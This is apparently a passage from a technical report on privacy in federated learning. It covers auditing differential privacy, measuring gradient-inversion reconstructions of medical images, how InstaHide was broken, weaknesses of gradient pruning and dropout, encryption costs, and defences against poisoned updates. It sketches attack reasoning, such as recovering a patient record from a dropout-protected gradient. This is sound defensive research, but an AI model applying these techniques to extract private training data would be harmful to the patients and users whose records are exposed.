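The recipient of a model that someone else trained can't plant canaries in its training data. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) audits such a model without them. However, known members and non-members may differ for reasons unrelated to training, and the auditor has to correct for those differences. For example, if all the members are patients from 2024 and all the non-members are patients from 2026, an attack may only be detecting the year.

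### Why a failed attack proves little

A privacy claim covers every dataset and every attack, so a single successful attack can refute it, but a failed attack does not prove it. *Practical Auditing of Differentially Private Graph Release Mechanisms* (2026) therefore treats a bound below the stated ε as inconclusive.

The choice of attack and data can change the result considerably. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) raised the lower bound up to threefold by using a better membership attack. In the audits over 980,000 models, training on 100 examples instead of 60,000 more than doubled the bound at the same nominal ε, when it was above 1. The clearest warning is in the final-model column of the table above, where the estimate without any noise is 4.60 even though the true ε is infinite. The ε values that Yıldırım and colleagues estimated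 for their encrypted system need the same caution.

A failed attack is stronger evidence that the protection works if the same attack succeeds with the protection switched off and, where the theoretical limit is known, comes close to it. Andrew and colleagues' attack meets both conditions when it has access to every round, with an estimate of 89.4 against a limit of 100.

### Measuring reconstructions

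Hospitals also want to know whether anyone could rebuild a patient's X-ray, so the tester runs gradient inversion and compares the result with the original. Besides the peak signal-to-noise ratio, researchers often use structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local brightness, contrast and pattern. SSIM is 1 for identical images and near 0 for unrelated ones. Another measure, LPIPS, compares how a neural network represents the two images, and higher values mean the images are less similar.

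Averages can hide the worst cases. In *Revisiting Gradient Pruning*, Xue, Hu and colleagues tested a defence that transforms the training images. Against a malicious server, the average SSIM was 0.51, but the best reconstruction scored 0.93. A hospital should therefore check the result for the most exposed patient. Even a low score does not guarantee privacy, since a blurred X-ray may still show a pacemaker.

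The test conditions should favour the attacker, with small batches, early training rounds and a server that has similar images. In *Safeguarding Federated Learning from Data Reconstruction Attacks via Gradient Dropout*, Sotthiwat, Zhang and colleagues found that noise levels that protected batches of eight images reasonably well could fail to protect a single image. For chest X-rays, a realistic attacker could train its reconstruction method on public X-ray collections.

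### How much noise stops a reconstruction

*Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Noor, 2025) varied the noise and the clipping bound on images of handwritten digits. In the attack, a malicious server added a sorting layer to the models of five clients, each with 64 images. Noor measured accuracy separately, without the attack and with 500 images per client.

| Stated ε | Clipping bound C | LPIPS | Accuracy |
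|---|---|---|---|
| 8.31 × 10¹⁵ | 10 | 0.31 | 75% |
| 8.31 × 10¹² | 10 | 0.55 | 45% |
| 8.31 × 10¹² | 10,000 | 0.59 | 25% |
| 8.31 × 10⁶ | 100 | 0.59 | 6% |

Noor counts an LPIPS above 0.5 as high privacy. By that measure, the reconstructions became very poor at an ε in the trillions, which is too large to guarantee any privacy, and accuracy had already dropped to 45% or less. An accuracy of 6% is worse than guessing among ten digits.

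The two middle rows have the same ε but very different accuracy, because raising C from 10 to 10,000 adds a thousand times more noise without improving the guarantee. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about well-chosen settings. The model in the TensorFlow tutorial discussed earlier reached 79.6% accuracy at ε = 2, with 120 people per round and adaptive clipping.

Sotthiwat and colleagues added noise of a fixed size without clipping, so their results have no ε. For chest X-rays, noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 reduced the SSIM from 0.89 to 0.36, and 0.01 reduced it to 0.02. On CIFAR-10's small photographs, noise of 0.01 also lowered accuracy from about 89% to 60%.

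Xue and colleagues used the same noise of 0.01 with ten clients, and accuracy fell from 93.6% to 76.0%. The noise helped against an attack that matches gradients, lowering the SSIM from 0.95 to 0.33. It did almost nothing against a malicious server with a sorting layer, lowering the SSIM only from 0.93 to 0.90.

### Why reconstruction and ε can disagree

Reconstruction can fail even at a very large ε because it has to recover many unknown numbers, whereas ε limits what an attacker can learn about a single yes-or-no question. For example, suppose an update has length 1 in a model with a million parameters, and each parameter receives noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The noise vector has length about 100, which hides the update from an attacker who doesn't know what to look for. But an attacker with a candidate update can measure how far the noisy result points in that direction, where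 the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.1. A correct candidate therefore stands out by ten standard deviations. Here μ is 10 and ε is about 92 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Reconstruction would probably fail, while membership inference would almost always succeed. An attacker who already knows more about the patients has fewer candidates to distinguish, which makes reconstruction more like a membership test.

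Reconstruction can also succeed despite noise that ruins the model, if nothing limits the size of the gradient. In the linear-layer example, the patient's record (2, −1) produced the row (1.0, −0.5) and the bias gradient 0.5. Noise of 0.01 changes the recovered values by only a few percent. A malicious server can design the model to make these gradients a hundred times larger, so that the noise barely affects the reconstruction but still disturbs the ordinary layers that the model needs. This may explain the SSIM of 0.90, although Xue and colleagues suggest that the noise partly cancels when the server adds up many gradient entries. Clipping to length C prevents this amplification and ensures that noise proportional to C is large enough to affect the reconstruction. Clipping alone does not stop the attack, because it shrinks the row and the bias gradient together and leaves their ratio unchanged.

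These experiments also overstate how much accuracy a well-designed combination would lose. In them, the server sees each client's noisy gradient, so every client must add enough noise to protect its own message. Under secure aggregation, each client could add just a small share of that noise.

### InstaHide

Weak noise often defeats the known reconstruction attacks, but InstaHide shows the danger of giving up the formal guarantee and choosing a disturbance only because it stops those attacks without harming the model. Huang, Song and colleagues proposed InstaHide in 2020 as a way to train on disguised images. The client mixes each private image with several others, some of them public, using random weights, then flips the sign of each pixel value at random and trains on the result. The designers related undoing the mixture to a hard problem, finding which few vectors from a large collection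 add up to a given total, but they did not prove that breaking InstaHide was equally hard.

Carlini, Deng and colleagues broke it later that year, in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?* They took the absolute value of every pixel, which made the sign flips irrelevant. A single disguised image looked like noise, but each private image was mixed into many disguised images. They trained a network to recognise which disguised images shared a private image, grouped them, and solved for the private image that best explained each group. The designers had published a challenge with 5,000 disguised versions of 100 private images, and the attack recovered recognisable versions of the originals.

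### Gradient pruning and gradient dropout

Soteria, a defence that disturbs only a fully connected layer, failed in a similar way. Sotthiwat and colleagues measured an SSIM of 0.03 on ImageNet photographs when the attacker used all the gradients, and 0.70 when the attacker ignored the protected layer.

Gradient pruning deletes part of each update, usually all but the largest entries. This reduces communication but protects unevenly against different attacks. When clients kept the largest 20% of entries, Xue and colleagues measured an SSIM of 0.04 against the sorting layer but 0.77 against gradient matching. Their own method, dual gradient pruning, removes the largest 5% and smallest 75% of entries. Each client stores what it removed and adds it to its next gradient before pruning again, so the model still learns from it. With this method, the SSIM was 0.05 against the sorting layer and 0.29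 against gradient matching, while accuracy stayed at 93.4%.

This is a good result against four existing attacks, but none of them was designed for dual pruning. An attacker who adapted to it would compare their guess only with the entries that survived, which are identifiable because the rest are zero. They would also combine several rounds, because clients send much of the removed information later. The supporting theory shows that pruning moves the gradient far from its original value, but that doesn't guarantee privacy. For example, doubling every entry moves the gradient by its entire length without hiding any information.

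Gradient dropout, proposed by Sotthiwat and colleagues, keeps each gradient entry with probability p, divides the kept entries by p, and replaces the rest with random noise. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was about 88%, compared with 89% without protection, and the SSIM stayed below 0.2. Sotthiwat and colleagues also tested the method against two attacks designed to handle disturbed gradients. One removes noise with a diffusion model before inverting the gradient, and the other learns from similar images how to turn gradients back into pictures. Neither recovered recognisable images, though the evidence for this is only sample pictures, without scores.

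Both attacks target disturbed gradients in general, and an attack that exploits how dropout works could do better. Suppose p = 0.6 and a client sends the gradient of one record through a fully connected first layer. For the record (2, −1), dividing a neuron's first weight gradient by its bias gradient gives exactly 2 whenever both entries survive, because the scaling by 1/p cancels. Both survive in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the neurons, and the other neurons give scattered values. With 100 active neurons, the attacker would see 2 about 36 times and could recover the patient's record. This calculation does not cover the convolutional networks in the published tests, but it shows why the method has no useful ε, because the surviving entries contain no noise.

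Pruning can still save communication in a system whose noise provides a formal privacy guarantee. If each client adds the full local noise before pruning, the pruning is post-processing and the guarantee holds. The guarantee does not hold when each client adds only a share of the noise, because every deleted entry also removes that client's share from the sum.

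## Working out the costs and choosing a design

A system that withstands every test may still be impractical to run. Encryption mainly adds traffic and computing time, while noise lowers accuracy. Hiding the updates also makes it harder to notice a faulty or malicious one.

### The size of an encrypted update

A CKKS ciphertext consists of two polynomials. If each has 8,192 coefficients and the modulus has 200 bits, the ciphertext takes

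2 × 8,192 × 200 / 8 = 409,600 bytes

Each ciphertext holds 4,096 values, which would take 16,384 bytes as ordinary 4-byte numbers. Encryption makes them 25 times larger, so an update with a million parameters, which needs 245 ciphertexts, grows from 4 megabytes to about 100. Sending it at 10 megabits per second takes 80 seconds instead of 3.

Doubling the number of coefficients doubles both the size of a ciphertext and the number of values it holds. The expansion therefore depends only on the modulus, and equals its length in bits divided by 8. Multiplications use up the modulus, so a server that only adds can use a shorter one. The table compares the options for a million parameters.

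| Protection | Upload per client |
|---|---|
| None, 4 bytes per value | 4 MB |
| Masks, 16 bits per value | 2 MB |
| Masks, 26 bits per value | 3.3 MB |
| CKKS, 60-bit modulus | 30 MB |
| CKKS, 200-bit modulus | 100 MB |

Masked updates can be smaller than unprotected ones because the clients round the values before masking them. The figures for masks exclude the keys and key shares, whose size does not depend on the model.

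Homomorphic encryption usually enlarges the download too, because the server returns ciphertexts for the clients to decrypt. With masks, the server learns the sum and can send out the new model as ordinary numbers. Over 100 rounds of homomorphic encryption with a 200-bit modulus, each client would transfer about 20 gigabytes, which a hospital can handle but a phone on a mobile contract cannot. Encrypting only some parameters, or training only a small adapter, reduces the traffic roughly in proportion.

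### Letting the server do the heavy encryption

Hybrid homomorphic encryption makes the upload smaller. The client encrypts its update with a symmetric cipher, which uses the same secret key for encryption and decryption and hardly enlarges the data. The client encrypts only this short key homomorphically.

Suppose the client's value is 5 and the cipher turns the secret key into the number 30. The client adds the two modulo 100 and sends 35. The server has the key only in encrypted form, so it runs the cipher under homomorphic encryption and gets an encrypted 30. It subtracts this from 35 to get an encrypted 5, which it can add to the other clients' values.

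Running a cipher under encryption is slow because each multiplication takes a lot of computation. Cryptographers have therefore designed ciphers that need few multiplications in a row, including PASTA, which works with BFV, and Rubato, which works with CKKS.

Correia, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Learning*, combined PASTA with BFV to train a digit-recognition model with about 8,000 parameters. The model's accuracy was 97.6%, compared with 98.9% without encryption. Each client needed 12.5 seconds per round, compared with 17.9 with BFV alone. But the server needed 1,451 seconds to convert one client's update, so its work for a round with four clients took 1.6 hours, compared with 0.09 seconds with BFV alone. Conversion time grows in proportion to the model's size, so the same machine would need about 50 hours per client for a model with a million parameters.

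They also report that the upload shrank by a factor of more than 2,000, but this figure appears to leave out the encrypted key. In a follow-up, *Towards Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning using Hybrid Homomorphic Encryption*, Costa, Correia and colleagues (2026) report an upload of about 1.79 megabytes per client, nearly all of it the encrypted key. With the settings used, a single BFV ciphertext of about that size could hold all 8,000 parameters, so a well-packed system using only BFV would upload no more than the hybrid one. The hybrid method becomes worthwhile for larger models, or when clients send the encrypted key once and reuse it for many rounds.

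*A Privacy-Centric Approach* (Nguyen, Khan and colleagues, 2025) used Rubato with a network of 25,408 weights. The upload fell from 16.8 megabytes with CKKS to 1.05, but the download stayed at 16.8, so total traffic fell by only about half. Conversion took 39.8 seconds per client on a fast laptop, but the server can do 32.9 seconds of that work in advance. Accuracy was identical with and without encryption.

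The paper compares the hybrid upload with 0.56 megabytes for an unprotected model stored as text. Stored as 4-byte numbers, the same model would take 0.1 megabytes, a tenth of the hybrid upload. The server also has to receive a 738.5-megabyte encrypted symmetric key for each client. A client saves 15.8 megabytes per round, so its total traffic falls only if it takes part in at least 47 rounds, and a phone that joins only three would send more data overall.

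Both systems gave all clients the same homomorphic secret key, so a client who intercepted another's message could decrypt the symmetric key in it and then read the update. Costa and colleagues propose two fixes. In one, the client adds a mask to its symmetric key before encrypting it, and the server, which knows the mask, subtracts it while the key is still encrypted. This takes 0.02 seconds on the client and about 0.001 seconds on the server. In the other, the client adds a layer of RSA encryption to the encrypted key that only the server can remove. This adds 12 to 19 seconds per client on the server and makes the upload 22% to 31% larger. Neither fix noticeably reduced accuracy.

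An ordinary encrypted connection to the server would also stop clients from reading each other's messages, so the repairs matter mainly where that connection is missing or fails. The clients still share one homomorphic key, and Costa and colleagues assume that no client colludes with the server. If one did, the server could remove the mask or the RSA layer and pass the result to that client to decrypt.

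### How the division of data affects the cost

The cost of encryption also depends on which party holds which data. Yüksel studied this in a doctoral dissertation at Istanbul Technical University, *A unified framework for secure and intelligent ECG signal processing* (2026), defended on 17 February. The experiments used PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,799 heart recordings from 18,869 patients, divided among simulated hospitals that encrypted their exchanges with CKKS. Yüksel's summary of the work, *Towards End-to-End Privacy-Preserving AI for Real-Time ECG Monitoring* (2026), gives these results:

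| What the simulated hospitals held | Overhead of encryption | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Different patients, same measurements | 30% | 97.8% |
| Different patients, plus one party with heart-recording features for all of them | 58% | 98.2% |
| Same patients, different measurements | 456% | 99.9% |
| A mixture, with one party also acting as the server and holding the diagnoses | 1,200% | 97.1% |

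If the overhead applies to the whole training run, a 10-hour run would take 13 hours in the first case and 130 in the last. The difference probably arises because hospitals with the same measurements can train separately and only need to combine their updates. When each hospital has only some of a patient's measurements, none can make a prediction alone, so they also have to exchange encrypted intermediate values.

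The 99.9% accuracy in the third row is surprising, because training on the pooled data gave 98.5% and dividing the same measurements among several parties shouldn't improve the model. The figure may reflect a difference in the setup. The system also adds no noise, so its accuracy doesn't show how much protecting the finished model would reduce accuracy. In *Privacy-preserving AI can protect your heart data, the bill is the problem*, Zorz (2026) expects real hospitals to have higher costs than these simulated ones, because their data and networks are messier.

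### How much accuracy the noise costs

Noise adds no traffic, as Hallaji and colleagues point out, but it can make the model less accurate. If a round has n clients and the noise on the sum has standard deviation zC, the noise vector in the average has a length of about

zC√d / n

for a model with d parameters. With a million parameters and z = C = 1, this length is 100 for 10 clients, 1 for 1,000 clients and 0.01 for 100,000. The average of the clipped updates is never longer than 1.

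If the population and the number of clients in each round both grow tenfold, each client takes part as often as before. The privacy guarantee stays the same, and the noise in the average falls to a tenth. If only the number of clients in each round grows, each client takes part more often, so the designer has to add noise to keep the same guarantee, which offsets some of the reduction.

Rare groups lose more than these averages show. Suppose a round includes 990 phones whose owners write in a common dialect and 10 whose owners write in a rare one. The model already fits the common dialect, so updates from those phones have length 0.8, while updates from the rare-dialect phones have length 4. Assume that the updates within each group point the same way. Before clipping, the rare dialect accounts for 40 of the total length of 832, or 4.8%. Clipping at C = 1 reduces this to 10 of 802, or 1.2%.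 Noise with a standard deviation of 5 is then half as large as the rare dialect's contribution of 10, but less than 1% of the common dialect's 792.

Training for more rounds helps, but the privacy guarantee limits what a model can learn from very few people. If μ is 0.5 for one patient, it is 2 for a group of four. Even the strongest attacker could detect the group's presence only 37.2% of the time at a 1% false-alarm rate. A model that had clearly learned to recognise a disease from those four patients would let an attacker detect them more often than that. A hundred patients with the disease could influence the model enough for it to learn to recognise the disease.

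Adding noise doesn't always widen the accuracy gap between groups. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023), which started from pre-trained models, found that the differences between demographic groups were no larger in its private medical classifiers than in ordinary ones. Designers should still measure accuracy separately for each group that matters. A hospital can also fine-tune the shared model on its own patients without noise, as long as it does not share the resulting model and protects the model's predictions.

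### Updates that nobody can inspect

A server that can read the updates can clip them and discard suspicious ones. Secure aggregation prevents the server from doing either. It also cannot stop clients from submitting malformed updates, as *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) notes.

An unclipped update weakens the privacy guarantee only for the people whose data produced it, because removing any client that clips correctly still changes the sum by at most C. A hospital with a mistake in its clipping code therefore puts its own patients at risk, and encryption prevents anyone else from seeing the mistake.

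### Proving that an update is short enough

A client can prove that its hidden update is no longer than C:

1. It sends a commitment to each value, which hides the value but prevents the client from changing it later.
2. It gives a zero-knowledge proof that the squares of the committed values add up to at most C².
3. It also proves that its masked or encrypted update contains the same values.
4. The server checks the proofs and adds only the updates that pass.

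Cryptographic protocols work with remainders, so a long update can appear to have zero length. Modulo 101, for example, the update (10, 1) has a squared length of 100 + 1 = 101, which becomes 0. The proof must also rule out this wrap-around. *PINE* (2023), a protocol for updates that clients split between servers, does so using a few random combinations of the update's values. If the update is long, at least one combination is very likely to be large. The extra traffic is typically a small fraction of what the clients already send. An earlier method checked the length only approximately and could accept updates 50 times the allowed length.

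Rounding causes a smaller problem in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026). Clients scale their updates to a fixed length, but a rounded update rarely has exactly that length, so the proof has to allow a narrow range of lengths.

*Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) adds length proofs to secure aggregation with a single server. Each client encrypts its update under its own short key, and the server adds up the ciphertexts. A committee of clients then helps the server recover the sum of the keys, which is enough to decrypt the sum of the updates. Each client proves that it did its part correctly, and the server excludes any that fail, whereas some earlier systems had to abandon the whole round when they detected cheating.

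Armadillo needs three rounds of messages, however many clients take part. In the paper's comparisons, the best earlier system with the same protection needed from three to over four times as many rounds and took up to 8.9 times as long to compute a sum. The privacy proof assumes an honest-but-curious server, and the tested settings allow for at most 5% of clients being corrupt and another 5% dropping out.

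Length proofs limit how much damage each malicious client can do, but they don't detect a short update trained on false labels. They are also hard to combine with noise shares. With 1,000 clients, a million parameters and σ = C = 1, a single noise share is about 32 long. If clients prove the length of the noisy update, the limit has to be at least 32, and an attacker can use all of it for a harmful update. Clients could instead prove the length of the update before adding noise, but the server would still need evidence that the noise is genuine.

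### Comparing encrypted updates

Some systems try to recognise harmful updates by comparing them under encryption. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Defense*, describe one called DDFed, in which each round works as follows:

1. The clients scale their updates to length 1 and encrypt them with CKKS.
2. The server adds noise to the last layer of each encrypted update and measures how closely it points in the same direction as the last layer of the previous model.
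3. The clients decrypt these scores and vote to keep the updates that score above the average.
4. The server combines the original, noiseless versions of the chosen updates.
5. The clients decrypt the new model and clip it.

The tests used images of digits and clothing, a network with 225,000 parameters, and 30% malicious clients. DDFed resisted three known attacks with little loss of accuracy, although recovery from one of them took 10 to 20 rounds. Each round took about 12 seconds instead of 10.

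The system requires an honest majority of clients and, like the hybrid systems, gives them all the same decryption key. A malicious client could skip the scaling and send a longer update to raise its score, and the server couldn't detect this without a proof of the update's length. Keeping only updates with above-average scores can also exclude an honest hospital whose patients differ from those at other hospitals, which would further disadvantage rare groups.

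Xu and colleagues report that DDFed still works when ε for the scores is 0.01. With δ = 10⁻⁵, their formula then requires noise about 480 times as large as the sensitivity, which should hide any difference between the scores. DDFed may still work because the formula gives one noise vector for the whole round. If the server adds the same vector to every update, all the scores shift by the same amount, and anyone can cancel the noise by subtracting one score from another. In any case, this ε doesn't cover the released model, which contains no noise.

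*FLiPD* (Chandran, Önen and Schneider, 2026) uses two servers instead. The client sends one server a short random seed and the other its update, masked with numbers generated from that seed. Sending 100,000 parameters this way takes 0.4 megabytes, the same as an unprotected update, while two earlier systems needed more than 50. The servers jointly count how many bits differ between each pair of updates and drop any update whose total is unusually high or low. Each server then adds noise to the sum.

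The small uploads require more communication between the servers, which exchange 7 gigabytes per round with 100 clients and 100,000 parameters. One passage in the paper describes this as the amount per client, which would make the total 700 gigabytes and better match the stated growth with the square of the number of clients.

The defence had mixed results. The table shows accuracy on phone motion readings and handwritten digits. In every row but the first, 20% of clients are malicious.

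| Attack | Motion: plain averaging | Motion: FLiPD | Digits: plain averaging | Digits: FLiPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 86.7% | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| False labels | 63.3% | 66.5% | 77.2% | 68.8% |
| Trim | 84.2% | 77.1% | 75.4% | 76.9% |
| Krum | 91.0% | 83.8% | 89.2% | 85.5% |
| Scaling | 93.7% | 88.3% | 90.7% | 89.6% |

Plain averaging, with no defence, was more accurate in six of the eight attack tests. One reason may be that counting differing bits is a crude way to compare numbers. The binary forms of 127 and 128 differ in eight bits, while those of 0 and 128 differ in only one.

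The privacy guarantee is also doubtful. Chandran and colleagues set the noise in each round according to how much the distances between that round's updates vary. As with a clipping bound chosen from private data, one client can change the amount of noise, and the stated ε doesn't account for this.

FLiPD also requires that the two servers follow the protocol and do not collude. Ma and colleagues think one organisation can rarely keep two of its own servers truly isolated from each other, and bringing in an outside operator adds work and risk. Wu, Luo and colleagues found in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Scheme With Mitigating Model Poisoning Attacks* that schemes with two such servers can still leak private data when malicious clients submit corrupted updates.

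Length proofs are currently the safer choice, because they enforce a clear rule and don't depend on guessing what a harmful update looks like.

### Millions of phones

For a million-parameter model trained with 6,500 phones per round, the server would receive about 650 gigabytes each round using CKKS with a 200-bit modulus, compared with about 24 gigabytes using masks. Phones also join too rarely for hybrid encryption to be worthwhile.

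The phones should therefore compute, clip and mask their own updates, and prove the updates' length. A program running in trusted hardware adds up the masked updates and adds correlated noise before it releases the model. Because the program supplies the noise, the phones can prove the length of their noiseless updates, and fake phones cannot reduce the noise that protects real phones' updates. Someone who breaks into the hardware would learn exact sums over thousands of people, but would still have to defeat the masks to read one person's update. Google's analytics system already combines additive encryption with trusted hardware, but training a model this way would need further engineering.

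If the operator's own data centre is the main threat, each phone should add a share of the noise, large enough to allow for dropouts and colluding clients. The designer then has to accept weaker length checks. If users and regulators accept encrypted uploads of the training data, Google's keyboard design needs less noise for the same privacy, but a hardware failure exposes people's text.

### Ten hospitals

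Suppose ten hospitals, each with 10,000 patients, train a model with a million parameters for 100 rounds. The privacy guarantee should cover individual patients, as in any small consortium. In each round, every hospital computes one gradient per patient from all of that patient's records, clips it to length 1 and adds up the clipped gradients.

Each hospital should add the full noise itself, with a standard deviation of 10, and then mask its total. This gives each patient μ = √100 / 10 = 1, or ε = 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵, even if the nine other hospitals collude with the server or someone breaks the masks. For outsiders who see only the models, the noise of all ten hospitals combines to give μ = 0.32, or about ε = 1.2. The noise vector in the average has a length of 0.32, while the average gradient can be at most 1 long, so with this many patients the noise is acceptably small even when every hospital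 adds the full amount.

The masks hide each hospital's noisy total, which could otherwise reveal traits of its patients as a group. Homomorphic encryption would also hide the total, and hospitals can handle its traffic, but they would have to manage decryption keys, and the encryption usually relies on structured lattices.

Length proofs are of little use here because they can limit a hospital's total to 10,000 but can't show that the hospital clipped each patient's gradient. The hospitals should all run the same reviewed code, test it with canary patients, and check each new model on their own held-out records.

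If each hospital had only 100 patients, the same noise vector would be 32 times as long as the longest possible average gradient. The hospitals would then have to fine-tune a small adapter on a public model, train for fewer rounds, or use smaller noise shares and trust some of the other hospitals not to collude. If they held different measurements of the same patients, they would need a different protocol, and the heart-recording experiments suggest that encryption could make training several times slower. If the hospitals were not allowed to see the model, they would have to train it entirely under encryption.

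### One firm passing a model to another

Suppose a firm trains a model on the records of 100,000 customers and gives the parameters to another firm. Since the recipient can read them, only noise can protect the customers. The first firm should fine-tune a public model with clipping and central noise, then send the result over an ordinary encrypted connection.

The recipient can study the file for years, so the guarantee should be strong, for example μ = 0.5 (ε = 2) for each customer. If the firm uses all its records in each of 100 training steps, this requires adding noise with a standard deviation of 20 to the sum of the gradients. For an adapter with 65,536 values, the noise vector in the average gradient then has a length of only 0.05. The firm can inspect all its data and check its own clipping, so it keeps the oversight that encrypted aggregation would remove.

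The recipient can't confirm the guarantee from the parameters alone. It should ask for the values of ε and δ, a statement of whom they cover, and an outside audit in which the auditor plants canaries before training.

If the first firm wants to keep its parameters secret, the recipient can send encrypted records through the first firm's layers, as in CryptoTL, but every prediction then takes extra time and network traffic. If the recipient has suitable public records and needs only labels for them, many teacher models can label the records by noisy voting, without sharing any parameters.
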